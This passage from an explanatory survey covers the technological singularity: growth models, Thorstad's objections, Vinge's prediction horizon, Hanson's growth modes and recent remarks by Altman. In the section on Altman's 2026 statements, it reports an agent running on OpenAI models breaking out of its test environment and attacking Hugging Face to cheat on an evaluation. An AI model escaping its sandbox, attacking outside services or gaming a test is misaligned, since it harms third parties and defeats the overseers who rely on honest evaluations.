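where R is the rate of spending and A = 0.1733 sets the four-year doubling. The c² term leads to infinity for any positive R, after about 4½, 11 or 21½ years for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years of his middle case.

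Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely in practice. An AI might rewrite the software that manages its own work in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and soon stops yielding gains. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He therefore sketches a path in which progress starts as an exponential at human speed and becomes super-exponential as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than at the start, and eventually levels off. This could happen well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because the machines lack suitable training data.

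Ord's theorem also implies that a singularity is hard to detect in advance. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow super-exponentially but never reach infinity. Both of his conditions concern the whole infinite sequence of rounds, so no finite set of measurements can establish them.

### Infinite scores

Capability may even become infinite without anything remarkable happening, depending on how people measure it. Suppose an AI system does hour-long tasks and fails at one in a hundred. Its mean time between failures is 100 hours. If it fails at one in a thousand, the figure is 1,000 hours, and if it never fails, the figure is infinite. A graph of this measure would have a vertical asymptote on the day the system became perfect, while a graph of the percentage of tasks done correctly would rise to 100% and stop.

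Ord compares this infinity to the coordinate singularity at the Schwarzschild radius and warns that it could affect a widely used measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" of the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with 50% probability. A model with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the kind tested, however long they were, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning if the tasks did not require them.

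Changing the scale does not always remove an infinity. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, so whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. But if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Ord's test for a singularity therefore gives the same result on both scales.

Measuring intelligence on a scale with a maximum removes the infinity. If a measure A goes to infinity, 1 − 1/A only approaches 1, and the same conversion works for any unbounded measure. Physicists can check whether an infinity in the description of a black hole results from the choice of coordinates, because curvature has the same value in all of them. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for intelligence, so whether an infinite score means anything depends on what a machine with that score can do.

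### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he questions whether growth would then continue until they were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. He considers such sustained acceleration extraordinary and puts the burden of proof on those who predict it. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper of the same title but "undersupported" in the published version, which is easier to defend.

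Thorstad finds little support in Chalmers, who argued that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person determined whether they could design a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers can limit his thesis to a certain class of machines and a certain number of rounds, but one observation is weak evidence even for 49 rounds.

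Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 model sets a machine's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that effort rises in proportion to intelligence I while difficulty falls as 1/I, so the rate is proportional to I². To support this, he imagined capacity doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell about 18-fold, and companies kept the trend going only by spending far more on research.

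This is Thorstad's main example of good ideas becoming harder to find, but the same figures support his opponents' case. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. An 18-fold rise in effort over the same period is only about 14% more effort per doubling. If each doubling of computing power also doubled the amount of AI research labour, the labour would grow much faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion, which depends on how much useful research extra computing power produces.

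Researchers disagree about that. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, replies to critics such as Thorstad. A reader argued on an online forum that many copies of one AI are not like many researchers, because they all have the same ideas. Davidson's co-author asked him to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer. The copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company hiring ever more people would have to accept less and less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Neither had data on large numbers of copies.

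Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong argument against an infinity, but as Ord points out, AI research that ran ten times faster would still make a decade of progress each year, without any runaway. *Rebooting the singularity* similarly distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak form is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

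Physical limits also restrict growth. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that each new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an infinity, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits of speed or intelligence. If he is right, those limits would eventually stop an explosion but not prevent it from starting, although the cost of factories could slow it much earlier.

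Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements. This argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure improvement. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, is one. But he can still question how these measures relate to designing better AI.

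### How far AI speeds AI research in 2026

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Ord's examples include better methods for training neural networks in 2016, a faster way of multiplying matrices in 2022, and, in 2026, writing the code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. Citing OpenAI among others, Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI companies also report that these tools speed up their own research. But each company publishes different statistics, and it is unclear which statistics would reveal a runaway.

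Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. Older models combine the two, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

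In his model, an explosion with fixed numbers of people and computers needs both kinds of progress. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, while the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and each task gets less. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, the two conditions are

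λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% advance in technology, μ is the percentage by which the same advance shrinks the human-only share of tasks, and σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. The condition on efficiency is Ord's λ > β with η added.

Tadepalli estimated both from recent data, using METR's time horizons to measure capability. He expresses each result as a return, the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research effort brings. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

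| Kind of progress | Best estimate of the return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both best estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above. When he varied the inputs within their uncertainties, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

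The 49% is not an estimate of the chance of an explosion, because the model counts the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need to train new systems and run experiments, either of which could hold them back. The model also assumes that returns will stay constant as AI improves, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad wants evidence for. It still partly meets his demand, because it ties the forecast to quantities that researchers can measure.

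Tadepalli's equations, like Jones's, are continuous, so the conditions that produce an explosion also produce an infinity. If each generation took some minimum time, the same returns could produce very fast growth but no infinity. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report how long their rounds of training take. AI could double the output of a laboratory's engineers while each new model still takes as long to train as the last.

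## The singularity as a limit to prediction

People could know how long an AI laboratory takes to train each new model and still not know what the resulting machines will do. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had this limit in mind when he first spoke of a "technological singularity", on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in *Omni* in January 1983, and the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage. He wrote that once people had created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

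### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave his reasons at greater length to a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He named four ways it might arise: a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close link between a person and a computer, or biological improvement of the human brain. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

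Vinge argued that a species usually adapts no faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such mental trials much faster still, and Vinge concluded that this would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

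Vinge called a human mind that merely ran faster "weakly superhuman". At a million times normal speed, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds but still think human thoughts, just as a dog's mind running very fast might never reach a human insight. He expected the real strangeness to come from "strongly superhuman" minds, which could copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. Our notions of the self, and of good and evil, assume separate minds, so they might no longer apply.

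Vinge and von Neumann both expected an unknowable future, but for different reasons. Vinge read Ulam's sentence as saying that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress, which would eventually become too advanced for anyone to know what came next. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, Vinge called that idea "not quite the same thing" as his own. He expected the future to become unknowable because technology would create something smarter than people. Without that, he thought, progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

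In his 1993 paper, Vinge describes the essence of the singularity in two ways. In one place he says it is superhumanity, and in another he says it is the "intellectual runaway", which is Good's idea. A superhuman machine that never improved on itself would fit only the first description.

Vinge's evidence that people could not see past the singularity came mostly from fiction. Science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully, he reported, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their extrapolations reached it soon. But a novelist needs much more detail than a forecaster does. An author who cannot write a superhuman character's dialogue may still have a fair idea of how the change would affect other people. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes how authors get round the problem, for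 instance by telling the story through animals or through people whom the change has passed by. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial period in suspended time and come out after everybody else has gone.

### Predicting a mind cleverer than one's own

Yudkowsky (2007) explained the reasoning behind Vinge's wall using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. Likewise, you could predict the actions of a superhuman intelligence only if you were just as intelligent. So once such minds control events, nobody can predict the future at all.

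The first step is roughly right. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof of it by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. The proof has a gap, because someone might predict the decisions without understanding them by running a copy of the machine, just as anyone can predict a chess program's moves by running the same program on a laptop. The proof also rules out only precise and consistent prediction, so it allows for cases like a beginner correctly guessing, as beginners often will, that Deep Blue is about to recapture a queen.

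The last step does not follow from the first. A beginner playing Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but can predict the result, with more confidence as the difference in skill grows. Under the standard Elo formula for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. A lead of 800 raises this to 99%, and a lead of 1,200 to 99.9%. Yampolskiy draws the same distinction, writing that the developers of such programs did not know what a program would do on any given turn, only that it would try to win.

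This kind of foresight depends on knowing the machine's goal. In chess the rules define that goal, but nothing does so for a machine acting in the wider world. Yampolskiy adds that even a known goal leaves much uncertain, since there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state and most of them have harmful side effects. If someone asks a superhuman machine to end a disease, it may be safe to predict that the disease will end but impossible to predict the side effects.

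People may also need to predict less than they think. The programmer Hal Finney made this point with insects, which writers often use to illustrate how little we would understand of superhuman minds. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals. Since some people would try to catch it, that is a successful prediction, in as much detail as the butterfly needs. Fleas and cockroaches have even thrived among people. The comparison is only partly comforting, because it omits the species that people have wiped out.

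### Fog or wall

Finney was writing in a discussion of Vinge's idea that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Hanson asked 34 people to comment, according to his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and anyone could then join in for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that wanted to transform human life through technology.

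In his own comment, Hanson attacked Vinge's statement that people would understand their successors no better than goldfish understand people. The comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand those well above it. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't grasp anything abstract. People have general language and a science of minds, so they can understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. Many people together can also understand things that no single person does. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon.

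A limit to prediction may recede as a forecaster approaches it, like fog, or stay at a fixed date, like a wall. Suppose she can see usefully across two doublings of technology, however long they take. If technology doubles every ten years, her prediction horizon, the date beyond which she can no longer usefully foresee events, is always twenty years away, so it moves forward a year with each year that passes. If technology instead follows the hyperbolic curve x = 1/(1 − t), two doublings always take three quarters of the time left before the singularity at t = 1. At t = 0 she can see as far as 0.75, and at t = 0.5 only as far as 0.875. Her horizon moves forward only three months for each year that passes, and she never sees as far as the singularity.

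Very fast growth could produce something like Vinge's limit to prediction without any superhuman minds. Vinge placed that limit at the creation of such minds, however fast technology was growing by then. Hanson objects that nothing about their creation would suddenly make a future that was already hard to predict impossible to predict.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and argued that predicting something only requires thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence made it very probable. On this definition, anyone who can rule out some futures has made a prediction, and physics rules out many. Faster-than-light signals, for example, appear to be impossible even for a superhuman machine.

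People can also discover new limits from known physics. In 1982 physicists used only rules known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen therefore considered it defeatist to stop thinking about what comes after the singularity. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had shown some clear goals to be unattainable. But such limits are little help in answering what most people want to know, such as whether there will still be people. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

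Bostrom complained that Vinge had treated three separate claims as one. Bostrom called them verticality (extremely fast progress), superintelligence and unpredictability. If the first two turned out true and the third false, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom admitted that the choice was purely verbal, but thought that people who left it open would misunderstand one another.

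He also thought unpredictability the weakest of the three. It is a very strong claim, because it means that we cannot know anything about the later world, not just that we don't. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a good way, since they could not tell which actions would help. An unwelcome consequence does not make a claim false, but this one creates a difficulty for Vinge. In 1993 he had compared people to someone starting an avalanche, who can choose the first push but may not know which is best. If nobody can know anything about where the snow will go, there is no reason to prefer one push to another.

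Bostrom answered the claim of unpredictability with some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was that the future contains a small number of "tracks". A superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it and have the power to reshape the world to suit them. One would need only to find out what the most influential people valued at the time to foresee the result.

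This last prediction assumes that the makers give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom noted that they might fail, and treated failure as a serious mistake that would need explaining. If failure is likely, we can predict little from the makers' values. Bostrom also accepted that people might know what a machine would maximise and still be unable to work out what the resulting world would look like, or to imagine living in it.

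### What Vinge kept

Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that progress would then take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He denied that anything would become infinite. The prediction horizon was only part of what he had meant by "singularity". He had chosen the word because in physics it marks a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed.

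This version makes Bostrom's question easier to answer. Superintelligence is essential, and Vinge described extreme speed as a plausible side effect. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, so a few successful forecasts would not rule out a singularity.

Vinge called "less understandable" the mild form of his claim and thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for it. Over the previous five or ten years, a more level-headed picture had come to seem plausible to him. In that picture, a superhuman being would be unusually competent but not especially mysterious. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind but have extraordinarily good intuition, because far more unconscious processing would support it, much as people already rely on mental processes they aren't conscious of.

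In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later he gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. That is a little harsh, since even this mild claim separates superhuman minds from other causes of change, but it fairly reflects how much the defence weakened Vinge's claim. His critics could accept the mild form without changing their minds about much, and nobody in the exchange gave a convincing argument from it to the stronger claim that we cannot see past the singularity.

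Vinge did think people could tell whether the singularity was coming. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why it never happened. They might cite what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If hardware doubled in effectiveness every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount each time, with no runaway growth. He conceded that he had no measure of software's effectiveness, so this was not yet a real law.

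He proposed watching how people built very large systems. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. His dates, about 2008 to 2013, were if anything a little too early, but he was right about the direction. Engineers now train the leading AI systems as neural networks instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and often cannot explain why a system did what it did. This supports his first point, and gives some support to the second well before machines surpass people at everything.

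### Three claims that come apart

Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the 1998 exchange as an enthusiast, later sorted writers on the singularity into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely |
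| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Cleverer minds can make themselves cleverer still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, which soon leads to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such minds are predictable and won't speed up progress. The strong form of the intelligence explosion is a forecast of what superhuman minds will do, so someone who thinks they are absolutely unpredictable can't hold it either. Yudkowsky called the usual mixture of these claims "Singularity paste". The online forum LessWrong repeats his division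 on its wiki and describes the intelligence explosion as its main concern.

The writers he classifies do not fit neatly into his scheme. Even in 1998, Vinge had reservations about the strong claim, and his 1993 paper belongs to the third school as much as to the second. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg cites that paper as an example of using several meanings of "singularity" at once.

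Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, counted nine meanings of "singularity". Some resemble Yudkowsky's schools. Others include a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies, and a crisis in which growing interconnection brings larger rewards but also more instability, until the system has to change. Another is infinite progress by a fixed date, which few people, if any, expect. The word can also mean the inflexion point, when technological growth is fastest and begins to slow. Someone who predicts a singularity in this sense expects acceleration to end, but most listeners will understand nearly the opposite.

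Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion point as a definition of the singularity offered without an argument. That is true of the version he quotes, from an old Extropian document, but Modis used S-curves to argue for the definition, whether or not his fits are convincing.

Bostrom's three claims are also independent as matters of fact. Growth can become extremely fast with no superhuman minds at all. Among the economic models that Sandberg reviews is one with a fixed population, in which K stands for capital, such as machines and buildings, and A for technology. Leaving out the constants, it reads:

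dK/dt = K^α A^(1−α) and dA/dt = K^β A^θ

Better technology makes capital more productive, and more capital helps researchers improve technology. This feedback can produce a finite-time singularity if β + θ is greater than 1, even though nobody in the model becomes more intelligent. With α, β and θ all equal to 0.6, technology and capital would each grow more slowly than exponentially if the other stayed constant, but together they reach infinity at a fixed date.

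Superhuman intelligence does not require accelerating progress. In a model that Sandberg bases on a sketch by Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. For example, if people are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 5 a year, the machines draw level after 18 years and reach 200 after another 20. Observers might still feel that the machines had suddenly improved, since people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

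Such a machine could also have a foreseeable effect. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. We could not guess how it would do this, but we would know to expect benches.

The future can also be unpredictable when neither growth nor intelligence changes. Alexander the Great died in Babylon in 323 BC, aged 32, leaving no heir able to rule, and his generals fought over the empire for decades. No one could have forecast a year earlier how it would be divided, although technology barely changed and people were no more intelligent than the generation before. His death fits Maxwell's idea of a singular point, where a small cause can have large effects.

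### "Past", "in" and "on the eve of"

All of these senses are in use today, sometimes by the same person. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that it was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is Good's sense, or the start of it.

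Altman can't have meant a limit to prediction, because his essay makes predictions. *Past the event horizon* (2025), Light In The Darkness' repost of Kahn's article, quotes him as saying that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The first prediction, made from beyond the supposed horizon, proved correct when AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026.

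*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman told the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this and other recent advances. Neither man defined the word, but Altman's earlier essay suggests a gradual transformation that people can live through almost without noticing, while Musk was reacting to a run of striking events.

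Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with both, but he defined a singularity differently, as something that would require AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models had escaped, but they were pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Neither Vinge's two points nor Good's argument requires machines to choose their own goals, so Jackson and Altman could agree about every fact of the incident and still disagree about whether the word applies.

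Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gentle version of the singularity with Kurzweil's, describing the latter as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That description fits Vinge better than Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by about 2029.

On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him at length. His earlier remarks had put us past the horizon in 2025 and inside by the summer of 2026, but these statements are consistent because he had changed what he meant by the word. He was now describing models much smarter than people, with abilities and speed that are hard to have any strong intuition about. He wanted to cap their intelligence relative to ours so that people can still "make good predictions about the future".

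This is Vinge's sense in its mild form, except that Altman treats the prediction horizon as something people can keep at a distance by restricting how far and how fast AI may improve itself. Vinge considered such restrictions in 1993 and expected them to fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. The obvious answer to this objection is a limit that binds everyone. Sanders presents the proposal as a job for governments, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, presents it as an agreement among AI laboratories, which would not bind anyone who did not sign.

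### Whether to keep the word

The word "singularity" is loose enough that one person can use it in three ways within eighteen months, and people have been proposing replacements since at least 1998. Peter McCluskey, another of Hanson's commentators, complained that its mathematical overtones encouraged people to imagine an apocalypse, and suggested "the transcendence". Vinge liked the proposal. He thought the greatest weakness of his own term was probably that it suggested something going to infinity, though he noted that "transcendence" had religious associations. Max More, a philosopher in the same exchange, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon is relative to an observer.

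A more practical problem, according to Sandberg, is that many people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), Brad Templeton argued that the term misleads people who know the mathematics and is "meaningless to those who don't". (He wrongly described 1/x as growing exponentially near 0, when it grows hyperbolically.) He pointed out that Vinge's singularity involves no break in history, and compared it to the origin of language. Creatures without language could never have had poetry explained to them, but speech did not become capable of Shakespeare at any particular moment. He wanted a term that suggested a blind corner, but admitted that this would not convey the acceleration.

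His readers suggested replacing "singularity" with "technological phase change", "tipping point" or "the Emergence". Damien Broderick suggested "the Spike", the title of a book he had written. One reader defended "singularity", arguing that a self-improving machine might change everything within hours, and that historians could then point to exactly when it happened.

None of these suggestions would have cleared up the confusion, because each replaces one vague name with another. "Intelligence explosion" and "prediction horizon" are more useful because a speaker who uses one makes clear which claim they mean and what evidence would count against it.

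The old name has lasted anyway. In 2006 a reader of Templeton's page thought that a label only had to be pronounceable and not already in use, and rather liked the capital letter and definite article in "The Singularity". Templeton replied that he would not capitalise it. He wrote that there had been a few singularities before and might be more, so people could speak only of the next one.

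## Many singularities in history

Mark Zimmermann posted a list of past singularities in his online journal some years before Templeton wrote that there had already been a few. His half-page essay, *OnSingularities* (1999), begins with 1/x and sin(1/x), goes on to black holes and ends with human affairs. He wrote that societies sometimes go through or near singularities, meaning "abrupt catastrophic changes that don't connect smoothly with the past". His examples are revolutions, monetary collapse and mass migrations. He also takes the Crusades, the witch burnings, stock-market bubbles and the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s from Charles Mackay's 1841 book *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*. He describes Vinge's singularity as one that would affect all of humanity.

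Of these examples, monetary collapse comes closest to a mathematical singularity. A US dollar cost 4.2 German marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. The government then introduced a new mark worth a trillion old ones, and prices looked ordinary again. The near-infinite prices came from the unit of money, much as a coordinate singularity comes from the way something is measured. However, people who had saved in marks still lost their savings.

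Zimmermann also remarks that a singularity can control a function far away, as an anchor can control a ship. This is exactly true of some functions. If a ratio of two polynomials shrinks to zero at large distances, its behaviour near its poles determines its value everywhere. Historians have no comparable rule for deducing the rest of a century's events from its revolutions, so the mathematical comparison helps to identify dramatic events but not to explain what happens between them.

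### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson replaced the list of upheavals with a measurement of how long the world economy takes to double. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides history into a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Most inventions do not change that pace, and his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, counts even fire, writing and computers among those that did not. Some part of the economy may grow faster than the rest, but its growth normally slows as it becomes limited by the size of the whole economy. Very rarely, it keeps growing at the faster pace until it makes up most of the economy, and then the whole economy grows at that pace.

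Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, running from two million years ago to the year 2000. The early ones are largely population figures in another form, because the economic historian Bradford DeLong had worked out output from the number of people and how fast it was growing. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted just two population estimates, of ten thousand people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. His preferred fit has three modes:

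| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | 9.2 by 2000 |

The speed-up for foraging is measured against the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years. Growth under foraging was still so slow that a population of 10,000 would gain only about three people a century.

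Hanson also estimated how suddenly each mode took over. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, he set the total at

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. When a is very large, the total is close to the larger output, so the economy switches abruptly to the new growth rate. When a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the shift to farming and 0.094 for the shift to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and farmers could use many industrial inventions.

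Nobody has observed industry's estimated doubling time of 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years and, by his preferred fit, was still less than halfway through the transition. The fit implies that world product should have risen about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only about doubled.

Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well. In this fit, industry doubles every 15 years and has been dominant since 1903. It follows a mode that began in 1730 and doubled every 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. The fit implies 2.4-fold growth from 2000 to 2019, which is closer to the actual figure but still too high. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, this fit predicted a 35-fold rise in world product over the twentieth century, while his preferred formula predicted a 22-fold rise. The actual rise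 was 37-fold. The number of modes, and therefore of singularities, depends partly on the choice of formula.

Economic growth may not have separate modes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks whether modern growth is a new mode or the result of continuous acceleration. If growth has accelerated continuously, as on von Foerster's curve, there are no transitions to count. Hanson's modes have an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, which in his fit reached infinity in 2004. But each of his formulas has eight adjustable numbers, several more than a hyperbola, so it should fit better in any case. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* notes that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the record if one attributes every mismatch to error.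 The commenter also considers the data so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

### Hanson's forecast of a next mode

To extend the series, Hanson assumed that the size of each speed-up, and the number of times the economy doubles in each mode, are like random draws from the same distribution. In his preferred fit, repeating one of the three past speed-ups would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The four-exponential fit gives a range from about three weeks to four years.

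The dates vary even more. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the preferred fit would put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date would be 2072. The other fit gives dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson's earlier estimates, both from June 1998, also differ. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he suggested a faster mode within about 50 years, but in *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998) he read historical trends as pointing to about 150 years.

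In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson called the arrival of farming and of industry "singularities" and said there might have been two earlier ones. He wrote that another speed-up like the last two, of 60- to 250-fold, would shorten the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range roughly fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, but the economy has never grown that fast.

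Hanson suggested that a machine able to do most mental work as well as a person could cause the transition. In rich countries, about two-thirds of all income goes directly to wages, while farming, mining, energy and most other sectors are each too small for improvements in one to transform the whole economy. Manufacturers could also produce machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones. If the transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, Hanson expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and perhaps to grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

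If every growth mode lasted nine doublings and ran a hundred times as fast as the one before, an industrial era with a 15-year doubling time would last 135 years, and the infinitely many modes after it would together take less than a year and a half. Hanson considered such an infinity unreasonable and expected growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

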